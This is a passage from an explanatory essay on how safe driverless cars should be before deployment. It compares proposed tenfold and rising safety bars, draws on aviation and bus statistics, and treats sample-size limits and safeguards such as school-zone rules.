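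The table accounts only for chance, however. The human benchmark may also be wrong, as the disagreement over San Francisco's injury rate suggests, and more driving won't fix that. New software can make an old record less relevant. These problems justify some lasting margin, though a factor of 100 would be hard to defend for a fleet that has already driven hundreds of millions of miles.

### The comparison with aviation

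Families for Safe Streets, an American group founded by people whose relatives were killed or seriously hurt in crashes, proposes one of the strictest bars. Conner (2026) argues in *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* that comparing automated cars with human drivers is like judging a seat belt by whether it works as well as no seat belt. Commercial aviation shows that a complex and dangerous form of transport can become extremely safe if governments insist on it.

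Families for Safe Streets' *Safety First, Always* proposes a two-part Gain and Guard Rule. Before full commercial deployment, a system would have to reduce deaths, injuries and crashes at least tenfold, averaged across all the conditions in which it may drive. It would also have to be no worse than human drivers in any one set of conditions. Conner wants the tenfold requirement to rise toward hundredfold.

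How much safer flying is depends on the unit. Conner gives a figure of up to 1,000 times per passenger-mile. These are Goodall's figures for American travelers between 2008 and 2017:

| | Deaths of occupants per 100 million person-miles | Per 100 million person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger cars | 0.28 | 7.9 |
| Buses | 0.015 | 0.18 |
| Commercial flights | 0.001 | 0.52 |

Flying was about 280 times safer than driving per mile but only 15 times safer per hour, because planes are much faster. Goodall considers buses a better comparison, since they use the same roads and have trained drivers. Bus passengers were about 19 times safer per mile than people in cars, so a tenfold improvement for passengers is not an absurd goal.

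But buses killed 1.6 people outside the vehicle per 100 million miles, compared with 0.8 for cars, partly because buses drive in dense areas. The rates per hour are similar. A bar based on the safety of bus or airline passengers would therefore miss much of the danger that cars pose to others.

Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026), whose author contributed to the group's framework, argues that at least one company already meets the tenfold bar. Waymo meets it for serious-injury crashes, which are about 19 times rarer than the benchmark, but not for injury crashes, which are 82% rarer, a factor of 5.6. The IIHS figure for police-reportable crashes is a factor of 3. Since human drivers will keep hitting automated cars, a tenfold cut in all crashes may be impossible until most cars are automated.

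To show a tenfold reduction in deaths with 95% confidence, a fleet would need to drive about 2.75 billion miles without a death. At 5 million miles a week, that would take more than ten years, and a rule requiring such proof would hold back full deployment in the meantime.

The requirement never to be worse than human drivers in any conditions addresses Koopman's concern about concentrated harm, but small samples make it hard to apply. Suppose a regulator divides a fleet's driving into 20 kinds of conditions, and human drivers would have two injury crashes in each. A system twice as safe would average one in each. There is about an 80% probability that it would, by chance, have three or more in at least one category and appear worse than human drivers there.

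Changing Lanes suggests judging each category on more common events, such as minor crashes, insurance claims and traffic violations, and requiring a minimum sample size before the results count. This would make the rule workable, although a low rate of minor events doesn't guarantee a low death rate.

Other parts of the aviation model don't depend on the number 10. Streetsblog SF's *Driverless cars could save tens of thousands of lives* (2026) describes proposals for supervised testing in stages, independent investigation of serious incidents, and powers to suspend a company that keeps breaking traffic laws. A government could adopt all of these whether it set the bar at the average driver or the careful driver. Airlines didn't have to reach today's death rate before carrying passengers, and much of their improvement came from investigating crashes and acting on the findings.

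### A bar that rises

A rising bar could keep some of the benefits of an early launch while holding large fleets to a higher standard. Changing Lanes presents this staged approach as an answer to RAND. Under the Families for Safe Streets framework, companies could run supervised trials with cars two or four times safer than people and would need the tenfold reduction only for full deployment.

Applying a low bar only to small trials limits the harm if the cars are more dangerous than predicted. In a trial of 5 million miles, human drivers would have about 19 injury crashes at Waymo's benchmark rate. Cars that turned out to be twice as dangerous would have about 38, and a regulator could stop the trial before it reached that number. The same mistake across a tenth of American driving would injure far more people before anyone could correct it.

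A rising bar wouldn't necessarily cause the deaths that RAND's model attributes to waiting. In the simplified version of its example, cars are 10% safer in 2020, 50% safer by mid-2027 and 90% safer in 2035. A bar that matched these figures would delay cars only if they improved more slowly than RAND assumed, and then the benefits of early launch would also be smaller.

The limits on fleet size could still slow adoption, and with it the later savings. They could also protect the leading company, because competitors stuck in the trial stages would earn less and collect less data. Lower bars for trials reduce this problem, but only if companies can afford to keep running the trials until they qualify for the next stage.

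A regulator would also need to decide what happens to existing cars when the bar rises. If the bar rose from twice as safe as the average driver to ten times as safe, a fleet that was five times as safe would no longer meet it. Taking that fleet off the road would multiply injury crashes by about five on any miles that average drivers took over. It would be better to apply the higher bar to new vehicles and expansion, and to withdraw the older fleet only when a safer automated service could replace it.

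A stricter limit on the overall crash rate would not give pedestrians a choice about the risk or stop harm from concentrating on children. Addressing those objections requires separate safeguards from the first trial onward, including rules for school zones and a count of harm to people outside the car. The overall safety bar can rise later, but cars should not drive too fast past schools, even in a small trial.
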